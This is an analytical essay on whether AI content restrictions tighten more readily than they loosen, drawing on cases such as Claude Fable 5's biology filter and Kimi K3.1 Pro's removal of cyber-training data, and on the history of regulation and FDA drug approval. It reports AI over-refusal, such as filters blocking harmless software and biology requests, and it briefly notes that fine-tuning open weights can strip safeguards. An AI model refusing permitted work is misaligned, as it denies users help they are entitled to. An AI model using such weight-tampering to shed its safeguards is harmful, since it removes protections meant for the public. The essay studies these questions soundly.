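# Do AI content restrictions ratchet one way, and what could make them reversible?

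## What AI content restrictions are and what the ratchet claim says

A content restriction is a rule or mechanism that stops an AI model from giving some class of answers, to everyone or to some users. AI companies, and sometimes governments, impose these restrictions to keep models from helping with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm, but the restrictions also block people with harmless aims. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a first-hand case. Patro maintains salmon, a program that estimates gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and in June 2026 wanted help rewriting it in another programming language. Patro sent detailed instructions to Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic had just released. Anthropic's safety filter immediately flagged and rejected the request, and offered to pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8.

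If the filter had let every request of this sort through and one of them had helped somebody make a pathogen, reporters and legislators would have asked who loosened the filter, and they would probably have found out. Patro, whose request was blocked, lost some time and went elsewhere, and it is hard to imagine anyone at Anthropic losing a job over that. The ratchet claim starts from this difference. A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn in only one direction. The claim is that content restrictions likewise tighten readily and loosen rarely or never, even when the reasons for them weaken, because people are blamed for harm that follows loosening a restriction but rarely for the problems caused by keeping it.

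Blocking does sometimes embarrass a company. Patro complained publicly under a real name, and by August 2026 Fable 5's refusals on biology had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But much of the harm stays hidden, because customers who drift away don't file complaints. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago collected more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in generative AI tools, and found novelists who could not include violence in a historical story and artists who were blocked over an ambiguous word. One user reported being afraid of setting off arbitrary warnings "and then just not using it".

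### Where a restriction can sit

How hard a restriction is to loosen depends largely on where the company put it. The most visible place is written policy, meaning the terms of service and usage rules. Gao's team at the University of Chicago read the policies of 14 popular tools and found that most were thorough about what they prohibit, from hate speech to copyright violations. But the guidance was scattered across terms, FAQs and support pages, and few companies explained how to appeal. A company can rewrite a policy in a day. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported a reversal on 11 June 2026, two days after Fable 5's launch. But a policy affects users only through the systems that enforce it, and if a company relaxes the text without changing those systems, the same requests will still fail. The Reddit users also reported that identical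 requests had different outcomes, which a written rule alone would not produce.

Restrictions can also be written into the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. The company can change it by editing the text, without any new training. A user's article in Japanese, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, looks into complaints that Opus 4.8 had become worse. It notes that Anthropic regularly updates the system prompt on its Claude.ai site, while the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) stay fixed under a given model name. A restriction can therefore appear or disappear overnight while the model's name stays the same.

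A classifier, like the one Patro encountered, is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as restricted. Loosening it takes longer, because the company has to redraw the line between allowed and restricted content, retrain the classifier, and check that people still cannot word requests to get past it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic needed several weeks to do this for biology in the summer of 2026.

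The remaining layers lie inside the model. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then shape its behavior in post-training, often by having people rate its answers and reinforcing the ones they prefer. They train it to refuse during post-training. To loosen those refusals, a developer has to retrain the model, test it again and release it, which is likely to take closer to the interval between model versions than the weeks it takes to update a classifier.

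Outsiders can remove restrictions much more quickly if they have the model's weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download it, run it and fine-tune it (train it further). Refusal training and "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge the model has already acquired, offer weak protection in open-weight models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining.

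Removing material before a model learns from it is far harder to undo than other safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline that filters dual-use content, meaning content useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, out of the pretraining data. The filtering took less than 1% of the total training computation, and in language models of 6.9 billion parameters it suppressed knowledge used as a proxy for bioweapons expertise about as well as post-training safeguards did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which undoing a data filter took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning computation than undoing other safeguards. Glarou and Jaggi, using medical knowledge as a test case, alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with training that actively worked against the unwanted knowledge. At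 one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens (the word-pieces in which training text is counted) of medical text to bring this model up to an unfiltered model's level as they needed for a model that had only been filtered.

All this work aimed for durability because it was designed to resist attackers, but durability also makes filtering harder for the developer to reverse. A filter that takes under 1% of a training run's compute to apply may take most of another run's compute to reverse properly. Filtering also produces only one model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions a competing technique that can produce two, including one that keeps the dual-use ability for trusted users, and counts this as an advantage over filtering.

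The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided a large-scale example in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents as a further-trained version of the company's open-weight model Kimi K3. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks that reward success), but kept general coding material, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot made the cuts in reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final shaping, and left K3's original pretraining unchanged. Moonshot had noticed hacking skill rising as post-training grew, and traced it to security content in the general training data and to security tasks among the practice problems.

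Moonshot then measured the restriction's effect, which is unusual. Its test gives the model the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the compiled program, and asks for a working exploit of a recently disclosed flaw. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The cuts removed about a sixth of what one round of further training had added, so a restriction that is hard to undo can still have little effect. In December the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own tests in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated attack environments, the released model performed about as well as Claude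 Mythos 5, which AISI takes to represent the frontier of closed models in June 2026.

Restoring the skill missing from K3.1 Pro is easier for Moonshot than for someone who has downloaded the model. The downloader must find the data and train the skill in, while Moonshot already has a version without the cuts and could publish it. But Moonshot could not recall that version once people had downloaded it. An open-weight developer therefore cannot reverse a decision to loosen restrictions, whereas one that starts too strict can release a looser model later. That is a reason for caution, apart from any concern about blame.

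Moonshot's stated reason for the restriction, as quoted by AsiaOne, is that it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That reason will no longer apply once other models of equal skill are widely available, and observers can then check whether Moonshot lifts the restriction.

### Two errors and a blocking rule

Any filter makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks or the model refuses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as a case "where the system flags benign content". The habit of refusing such requests is called over-refusal. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through. Companies knowingly accept more of one mistake to reduce the other. When a user asked Fable 5 about mitochondria, the user got a notice instead of an answer, with a warning that the safety measures "may flag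 safe, normal content as well", according to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026).

A little arithmetic makes the trade exact. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm that follows from answering a harmful one, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. H should count only uplift, that is, what the model adds to what the person could already do with other available tools. If the same instructions are in any university library, H is close to zero however alarming the topic. Let a and b be the weights that the decision-maker puts on the two errors because of the blame each one brings. The decision-maker blocks if

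p·a·H > (1 − p)·b·B.

The left side is the expected blame for answering, and the right side is the expected blame for blocking. If H = 10,000 and B = 1, one harmful answer is as bad as ten thousand wrongful blocks. With equal blame, a = b = 1, the rule is to block whenever p exceeds 1 in 10,001. Even a company that cared only about total harm would thus block a class of requests with up to ten thousand innocent requests for each harmful one. If a rises to 10, so that blame for harm counts ten times as much, the threshold drops to 1 in 100,001, and the company will block up to a hundred thousand innocent requests to stop one harmful one.

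Even when blame is perfectly even-handed, a large enough harm can lead to a great deal of blocking. Patro's rejected request was an irritating mistake, but on its own it is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic was covering themselves. A filter can also be stricter because its wrongful blocks are less harmful. Patro's filter sent the blocked request to a less capable model. If that fallback cuts B from 1 to 0.1, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,001 with a and b still equal, the same threshold that tenfold blame produced. Counting refusals therefore couldn't distinguish a company with this fallback from one with tenfold blame.

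The rule treats p as known, which weakens it as a description of real decisions. Nobody has estimates good enough to distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a hundred thousand. A nervous manager can get the same result by picking the higher guess, without consciously weighting blame.

### Three claims under one name

People who say that restrictions ratchet may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often used to support another. All three can be described on one scale, which measures strictness by how many harmless requests a company will block to stop a harmful one. Each step up the scale is a tenfold increase, so the even-handed company above is at 4 (ten thousand) and the company with tenfold blame is at 5 (a hundred thousand). Here, "the ideal" means the even-handed level, which changes as models gain abilities, as defences improve and as dangerous knowledge becomes easier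 or harder to find elsewhere.

The mildest claim is that unequal blame makes restrictions stricter than they should be, but by a constant amount. With a = 10, the blame-averse company is always one step stricter than the ideal. It tightens when the ideal level of restriction rises and loosens by just as much when the ideal falls. Suppose 1 in 50,000 requests of a certain class is harmful. The even-handed company allows the class because the expected harm is 0.2 and the loss from blocking is about 1. The blame-averse company blocks it because it counts the harm as 2. If better evidence lowers the rate to 1 in 200,000, the blame-averse company counts the harm as 0.5 and allows the class too. It remains too strict overall, but its restrictions don't ratchet, because they loosen when the evidence supports it.

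A stronger claim is that loosening is harder than tightening, so restrictions lag behind the evidence. Loosening may bring blame, require retraining, or take more meetings to approve. Suppose the ideal strictness moves up or down by 1 at random at each moment. A company tightens as soon as the ideal is 1 above its current setting, but loosens only when the ideal has fallen 3 below it. Each time, it moves straight to the ideal. The lag is then bounded, because the setting is never left more than 2 steps too strict, and the average excess is two-thirds of a step.

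Only the strongest claim, that restrictions never loosen, describes a true ratchet. Strictness then follows the highest level the ideal has reached. Here is one run of nine moments, with all the rules starting from the same ideal.

| Moment | Ideal | Unequal blame (a = 10) | Loosens at a gap of 3 | Never loosens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
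| 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

By the ninth moment the true ratchet is four steps too strict, and it will get worse. An ideal that wanders at random with no upward tendency still sets new records from time to time, and the ratchet keeps every one. The expected excess is about 7.5 steps after a hundred moves and about 79 after ten thousand, growing roughly with the square root of time. (Real strictness has a ceiling, because a company cannot block more than everything. A true ratchet in practice would end with a whole topic closed.)

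The lagging company and the ratcheting company are identical from moments 3 to 5, so anyone who stopped watching at moment 5 could not have told them apart. Telling them apart gets harder as the lag grows. With a loosening threshold of 3, a loosening comes on average once in 12 moves. With a threshold of 10, it comes once in 110, and a short record will very likely contain none.

Counting changes is misleading for a related reason. In the lagging model, tightenings outnumber loosenings three to one over the long run, but strictness has no overall trend because each loosening is three times as large as each tightening. A list of ten new restrictions and three relaxations is therefore roughly what the model would produce without a ratchet.

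### The evidence that blocking destroys

So far we have assumed that the company knows where the ideal lies. In practice it has to estimate p and H, and blocking requests makes this harder. The company can in principle find out what happens when it allows a class of requests, but it can't observe whether a request it blocked would have done harm.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests in a class are harmful, a company needs to have allowed about 30,000 of them without any leading to harm. For 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. It collects none of this evidence while it blocks the class. An incident may reveal that the company was wrong to allow a class, but if it was wrong to block one, it hears complaints at most. Those complaints are evidence about B, the loss from blocking, but provide very little evidence about p.

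This is how a lag can turn into a ratchet without anyone intending it. The company is willing to loosen at a gap of 3. The true gap passes 3, but the company still uses its estimate of p from the day the block began, so the measured gap never changes.

The argument is strong but has limits. Blocking a request prevents the company from learning what an answer would have led to, but the text of the request remains, and a competent reader of Patro's instructions would have seen a software project. The text is less informative in dual-use work, where a vaccine developer and a weapon maker may both need to know how to grow the same pathogen. Evidence can also come from other models. If a rival's model or an open-weight one answers the same questions for a year, people can observe what follows, although tracing a particular harm to a particular answer is difficult. Allowing requests also yields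 less evidence than it might seem to, because a company seldom learns what a user did with an answer.

### What would count for and against each claim

A growing number of restrictions does not by itself support any of the three claims. Without the cuts, Kimi's score on Moonshot's exploit test would have risen from 33.3% to 90.5% in a single version. When abilities rise that fast, the ideal level of restriction rises too, and a company that tightens its restrictions is only keeping up with that level. The informative cases are those in which the reasons for a restriction weakened because the feared harm failed to appear, the information became freely available, or a better safeguard arrived.

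The best evidence for the claim that unequal blame makes restrictions stricter at a stable level would be a comparison of two risks of similar size, only one of which would put the company in the headlines. If the company blocked the newsworthy risk much more heavily, that would suggest blame is the cause, while similar treatment of both would count against it. The level is stable only if restrictions loosen as well as tighten promptly when the evidence changes, so this part of the claim is wrong if over-refusal keeps growing while the danger stays the same.

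The lag claim predicts that restrictions take longer to loosen after the reason for them weakens than to tighten after a new danger appears, and that loosenings are fewer and larger than tightenings. If much of the effort of changing a restriction goes into retraining, delays should also be longer for restrictions trained into the model than for those in a system prompt. Equal delays in both directions would count against the claim, as would a gap that widens without limit.

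A true ratchet is the hardest of the three to establish and the easiest to refute. Establishing it requires a long record in which the reasons for a restriction weakened substantially, preferably more than once, and the restriction never loosened. A single real loosening refutes the claim for that restriction, but it must change what the model will answer. A company can delete a sentence from its policy while the classifier continues to enforce it. It can also offer trusted access, meaning looser restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked, without changing the restrictions for everyone else. If a company launches a deliberately tight filter and keeps a promise to refine it, as Anthropic promised in the notice about mitochondria, that counts against the ratchet. But because the loosening was planned, it counts less heavily than the repeal of a restriction that nobody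 had undertaken to revisit.

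## Government rules and the case of drug approval

AI content restrictions have existed for only a few years, which is too short a time to tell whether they ratchet or are just slow to reverse. Governments have been adding and repealing rules for much longer. *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan's 1982 study of American protective regulation, has a chapter titled "The Regulatory Ratchet", and the phrase has remained in use.

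Their account centers on how hard it is for an agency to remove a rule. Ruhl and Salzman (2003), in *Mozart and the Red Queen*, retell one of the book's stories, about a California food official who tried to pare down rules on canning low-acid foods. Some of the rules dated from 1925. Experts and rival factions in the bureaucracy spent a year on a new set. Industry fought for changes, the lawyers turned the result into jargon that nobody would accept, and then citizens' health groups joined in. After three years the official had made little progress, and said the staff now "almost try to avoid having to change regs and standards".

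Ruhl and Salzman give three reasons why such efforts fail. The people who benefit from a rule are often few and organized, while the people it burdens are many and scattered. An agency gets little credit for removing a rule. And courts require the agency to justify the removal, which takes staff away from new work. Lee's *The Regulatory Ratchet* (2019), a strongly anti-regulation article about health care, adds that people rarely trace a cost back to the rule that caused it, so they respond by demanding another rule.

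These reasons don't all push in the same direction. DeLong's *Repealing Rules* (1983) called American regulation a one-way ratchet, but also pointed out that the law had no special procedure for repeal. To repeal a rule, an agency had to publish a proposal, collect comments and explain itself, just as it did to adopt one. A procedure that is equally slow both ways protects the status quo, including a lax rule, so a ratchet requires something else that makes tightening easier than loosening.

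The Incidental Economist's *Does Regulation Always Tighten?* discusses economist Robin Hanson's argument that if a disaster leads to stricter rules and a long quiet period never leads to looser ones, strictness can only rise. The blog's reply was that the conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is often false, because special interests weaken rules during the quiet years.

The economic historian Robert Higgs described a related pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which government grows abruptly in a war or depression and then shrinks, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. New agencies and legal precedents remain, and people who lived through the expansion have come to see it as normal. Econlib's *Government Growth* gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from World War II. Higgs also argued that governments in a crisis prefer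 measures whose costs are hard to see. Drafting soldiers, for instance, keeps much of the cost of an army out of the tax bill.

Higgs's ratchet holds only partly, since governments reverse much of each expansion. Whether it appears also depends on how growth is measured. The Independent Institute counts 1.9 million federal employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024, but the population more than doubled in that time, so the number per resident fell. Higgs would answer that headcount is the wrong measure, because the growth is in the range of decisions that government controls.

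### What a count of rules can measure

The stock of federal rules in the United States has risen steadily for most of the 20th and 21st centuries, according to QuantGov's *Regulatory Accumulation*. *Regulatory Accumulation* counts the terms "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited" in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains all the federal rules in force. The count rose from about 400,000 in 1970 to more than a million by 2016. But growth nearly stopped in the early 1980s, and the total fell by about 3% in 1996, when the Clinton administration was clearing out old rules.

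Page counts follow a similar pattern. The Mercatus Center put the code at over 170,000 pages in 2012, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* (2016) put it at more than 175,000.

The best comparison across countries comes from Christian Adam, Christoph Knill, Yves Steinebach and colleagues. For each policy area, they draw a grid with the problems a government might address (targets) on one side and the tools it might use (instruments) on the other, then calculate what share of the grid the government has filled in. Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach (2023) report in *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* that Italy's environmental grid went from 5% full in 1976 to 37% in 2018. Across 21 wealthy countries, the average environmental portfolio grew fivefold between 1976 and 2020. Unlike a page count, this measure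 doesn't rise when a law is wordy or merely restates an old one.

None of these counts shows that rules are stricter than they should be, because the ideal level of strictness may have risen too. The invention of the car, for example, created a need for road-safety rules. The counts also give equal weight to a rule that saves thousands of lives and a pointless form. Glicksman (2013), testifying to Congress, cited official estimates that the benefits of significant federal rules over ten years had exceeded their costs by as much as 16 to 1.

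A count of rules can also miss restrictions. *Stealth Regulation* (Graham and Broughel, 2014) collected cases in which agencies imposed large costs through actions that worked like rules but bypassed the formal process. A count can also include rules that hardly bind anyone. Environmental portfolios grew fivefold, but Hinterleitner and colleagues show that governments' capacity to carry them out stayed roughly flat, so officials may be enforcing a smaller share of the rules.

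A bigger problem for the ratchet claim is that some loosened restrictions are counted as growth in rules. Hinterleitner and colleagues note that when countries decriminalized abortion, they often replaced a short prohibition with detailed conditions. If an AI company replaced a flat ban with trusted access, its policy would likewise get longer even though the restriction had loosened.

### Rules that governments removed

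The deregulation of American transport is the clearest counterexample to a general ratchet. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and granted none. Congress ended most of these controls in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Congress also lifted many controls on trucking and railroads in 1980.

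Most of the airlines opposed repeal, and they were the kind of organized beneficiary that is supposed to make it impossible. But the board had no power over flights within California, which cost about half as much as flights of similar length elsewhere. This helped the reformers because passengers could see how much the restriction was costing them.

But the same decade brought many new rules on health, safety and the environment. Vaupel (1983), in *Regulation and Its Reform*, a review of a book by the future Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, complained that Breyer had lumped these rules together with those on prices and market entry. Vaupel saw strong arguments for deregulating prices and market entry, but thought the book barely touched on the difficulties of regulating "uncertain risks to life and limb". AI content restrictions belong with the health and safety rules, because lifting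 them could lead to deaths and public hearings, while deregulating airfares mainly risks higher prices.

The Reagan administration also tried to repeal safety rules, with mixed results. DeLong lists several repeals that courts threw out, including the repeal of a rule requiring automatic seat belts or air bags in cars and the repeal of a rule on smoking in airplanes. Later in 1983 the Supreme Court agreed that the government had not properly justified dropping the seat belt and air bag rule. Other repeals, mostly in broadcasting and transport, survived.

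Until 2017, presidents rarely tried to repeal their predecessors' rules, according to City Journal. Since then they have done so often. The first Trump administration reversed Obama-era rules on power plants and tailpipe emissions, and Biden reinstated them. Trump claimed to have eliminated 22 regulations for every new one. The Cato Institute, which generally favors deregulation, called this a dramatic exaggeration. The tally included proposals, delays and announcements, and courts blocked many of the attempts because agencies had skipped required steps.

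In January 2025 Trump went further and ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. The White House counted 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones in the 2025 fiscal year. But the order's definition of "regulation" includes guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how much binding law has been removed.

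Some government rules have been reversed. In 2025 Congress overturned more than a dozen Biden-era rules under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities cancel a recent rule with the president's signature. The act also forbids the agency to issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law, so it ratchets toward looser rules. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle standards based on it, and opponents challenged the repeal in court.

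This is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety rules never loosen. It fits better with a pattern in which rules stay in place until people who want them gone take power. That can happen even when the reasons for a rule haven't weakened. In the greenhouse case, the evidence of danger had, if anything, grown.

### Why drug reviewers are cautious

The argument from blame is most familiar in drug approval, whose effects researchers have measured for half a century. A reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a harmful drug, or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped. When a harmful drug is approved, the injured patients can be identified, doctors recognize the injury, and there is a signature on the approval. When a helpful drug is delayed or rejected, people die of the disease they already had, and their families generally never learn about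 the drug.

In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that he could not find a single congressional investigation into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals had been too frequent to count.

The FDA's best-known hero is Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, and Congress tightened the law the same year. Companies had previously had to show only that a drug was safe, and an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time. The 1962 amendments required substantial evidence that the drug worked. They also required the agency's approval, so a reviewer who did nothing now kept a drug off the market instead of letting it through.

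The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the amendments' effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year in the eight years after. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how many new drugs a market of a given size would produce, projected that forward, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He found little sign that the missing drugs were the useless ones. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

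The amendments probably don't explain the whole decline, because drug innovation was slowing in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had tightened its rules later and less. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America but only about threefold in Britain.

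Peltzman also seems too confident that the old market had weeded out bad drugs. The FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,050 of them ineffective. Peltzman could reply that doctors rarely prescribed many of these, but they still made up almost a third of the products reviewed.

A regulator can become stricter without being too strict. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat examined whether the standard for approving drugs is too strict. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial by luck. A higher threshold lets more useless drugs through but rejects fewer good ones. Isakov and her colleagues calculated the threshold that would do the least total harm for 25 of the deadliest diseases, using data on how much death and disability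 each one causes.

As a simplified example, suppose that half of all drugs tested work, and that a trial with a 2.5% threshold detects 90% of those. The best threshold is then 2.5% if approving a useless drug does three times as much harm as missing a good one. It falls to about 1.3% if approving a useless drug does seven times as much harm as missing a good one, and rises to 25% if missing a good drug does about 21 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

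Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, was around 25%, ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which many patients live with for years, it was between 1 and 2%, so the usual standard was slightly too lax.

Fear of blame alone would not produce this pattern, because an agency that only feared approving bad drugs ought to be too strict about everything. The pattern looks more like the result of applying one convention to all diseases without adjusting it. In practice, the FDA is more flexible with fatal diseases than the 2.5% figure suggests, so the real mismatch is likely smaller. An AI company that sets one blocking threshold for all of biology could make the same mistake, blocking too much in some areas and too little in others.

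### What loosened drug approval

If drug approval stays strict because its victims are hidden, making them visible should loosen it, and that is roughly what happened with AIDS. On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some carried cardboard tombstones on which they blamed the agency for deaths. Many were patients who expected to die before the usual trials ended. They had also learned enough about trial design to argue with the agency's scientists in detail.

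The FDA announced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases that same month. In 1991 it approved the AIDS drug ddI based largely on a blood measure, without waiting for proof that patients lived longer. In 1992 it made this practice a formal rule, called accelerated approval. The rule lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the company must then run trials to confirm the benefit.

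The pattern extends beyond one unusually effective protest. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had more patient organizations and more press coverage. This is encouraging for people with well-known diseases, but it also suggests that restrictions loosen in response to publicity, which may have little to do with where they do the most harm.

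A second change in 1992 affected the agency's budget. Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the agency promised to finish most of them by fixed deadlines, so delay now had consequences for the agency. The FDA hired more reviewers, and the typical approval time fell from about two years in the early 1990s to about one by the end of the decade.

Studies disagree about how this affected safety. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data and said their own records showed no reliable difference. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Nicholas Downing and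 colleagues, 2017) found a later safety problem, usually a new warning, in about a third of the 222 drugs it examined. Problems were more common among drugs approved close to the deadline and those given accelerated approval.

Faster reviews could still be worthwhile even with more safety problems. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to unsafe drugs. These figures depend on assumptions about how much each drug helped, but even the lowest estimate of years saved is higher than the upper limit for years lost.

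Some of the people who had demanded faster drug approvals came to think they had become too fast. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of the AIDS protests, asked the FDA not to approve a new drug, saquinavir, until a larger trial had shown whether it worked.

Accelerated approval also shows that a permissive decision can be hard to reverse. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The trial meant to confirm its benefit failed in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the maker contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. Congress had responded in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that confirmatory trials be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Drug regulation has therefore both loosened and tightened in response to evidence, though slowly in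 each case.

### Do people blame acts more than omissions?

Explanations of caution often rely on omission bias, a finding from psychology that people judge harm from an action more severely than the same harm from a failure to act. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron asked people about a tennis player who wants an opponent to eat something that will make the opponent ill. In one version the player recommends the food, and in another the opponent orders it and the player says nothing. Many participants thought the recommendation was worse, even though the intention and the result were the same.

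A year earlier, in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Baron had similarly found that many people would refuse a vaccine that could kill a child, even when the disease was more dangerous.

The vaccine result has not held up well. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, changed what they considered flaws in the questions and found no general preference for doing nothing. Jay Jamison, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman (2020) did replicate the tennis result, in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios*. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter (2016), in *Is There Really an Omission Effect?*, argue that one reason for the mixed results is that earlier experiments compared an act that broke a clear rule with an omission that broke a weaker one. When they made the two rules equivalent, the difference disappeared.

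If they are right, officials escape blame for withholding something useful partly because they have no stated duty to provide it. The 1992 review deadlines created such a duty. AI companies publish long lists of what their models must not do, and a written commitment to answer certain kinds of question might change how people judge a refusal.

None of these experiments compares loosening a restriction with tightening one. Both are acts, so omission bias alone would lead people to blame an official who added a harmful restriction as much as one who removed a useful one, and officials would leave the rules as they are. Omission bias produces a ratchet only if the harm from tightening is also harder to see than the harm from loosening.

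Prior events can even reverse the bias. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002) described soccer coaches whose team lost a match. If the team had also lost its previous match, participants thought a coach who had changed nothing would feel more regret than one who had changed the lineup. Participants were judging regret, not blame, but after an AI-assisted attack, people could plausibly blame an official who had done nothing more than one who had added a restriction that didn't work.

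Research published in 2021 by Gabrielle Adams and colleagues, which Hinterleitner and colleagues cite, is more relevant to adding and removing, though it also leaves out blame. People who were asked to improve something tended to add to it and overlook the option of taking something away, even when that was the better solution. A safety team could therefore accumulate restrictions simply because nobody thinks of removing one.

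### The case that agencies are not too cautious

Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, think the idea that agencies are overcautious is mistaken. They criticize the White House office that reviews federal rules, which they say checks strict rules but does little about lax ones. This approach would make sense only if agencies reliably erred toward strictness.

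They accept that the FDA might be cautious for fear of a scandal, but they doubt that the same reasoning applies to most regulation. Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency believes that a limit on some air pollutant leaves a one-in-a-million risk of fatal cancer, and the true risk is ten times higher. The harm from this lax limit would stay hidden, because the deaths would come thirty years later among people exposed to many other causes of cancer, and nobody could trace them to the limit. By then, the official who set it would have retired. The costs of a strict limit, by contrast, would fall immediately on companies that know which members of Congress to call.

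Agencies do make cautious assumptions when the science is uncertain, but Bagley and Revesz point out that Congress often orders them to by requiring a margin of safety. Public fear doesn't always push agencies toward strictness either. People worry a lot about nuclear power, which experts consider very safe, and very little about radon gas in their homes, which experts consider dangerous. An agency that follows public opinion will regulate nuclear power too strictly and radon too loosely.

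An agency can also grow without being strict. In the 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, under pressure from Congress and the courts, largely stopped writing new safety standards and turned to recalling cars. Its staff and budget peaked while the costs it imposed on carmakers fell.

Ellig, McLaughlin and Richards (2023), in *Regulatory System Design*, argue by contrast that people who join an agency tend to believe in its mission or come to overvalue it. They add that any incentives officials have often reward more regulation over better regulation. Bagley and Revesz had already answered much of this. They argued that most officials care more about their careers and professional pride than about ideology, and that some agencies attract people who favor the industry. They also conceded that there is no systematic evidence either way on whether officials' beliefs bias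 what agencies do.

On balance, Bagley and Revesz make the stronger general argument, because they consider who can see the harm and who is organized enough to complain, which vary from case to case. AI companies' restrictions partly resemble both of their examples. If a chatbot helps with a cyberattack, investigators may find the conversation within days, with the company's name on it. The harm is then much more like that of a bad drug than a cancer that appears thirty years later. The people a filter blocks are as scattered as the patients who never learned that a drug was awaiting approval, but the company loses their business and, unlike a drug reviewer, can see them leave for a competitor.

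## Laws that expire unless renewed

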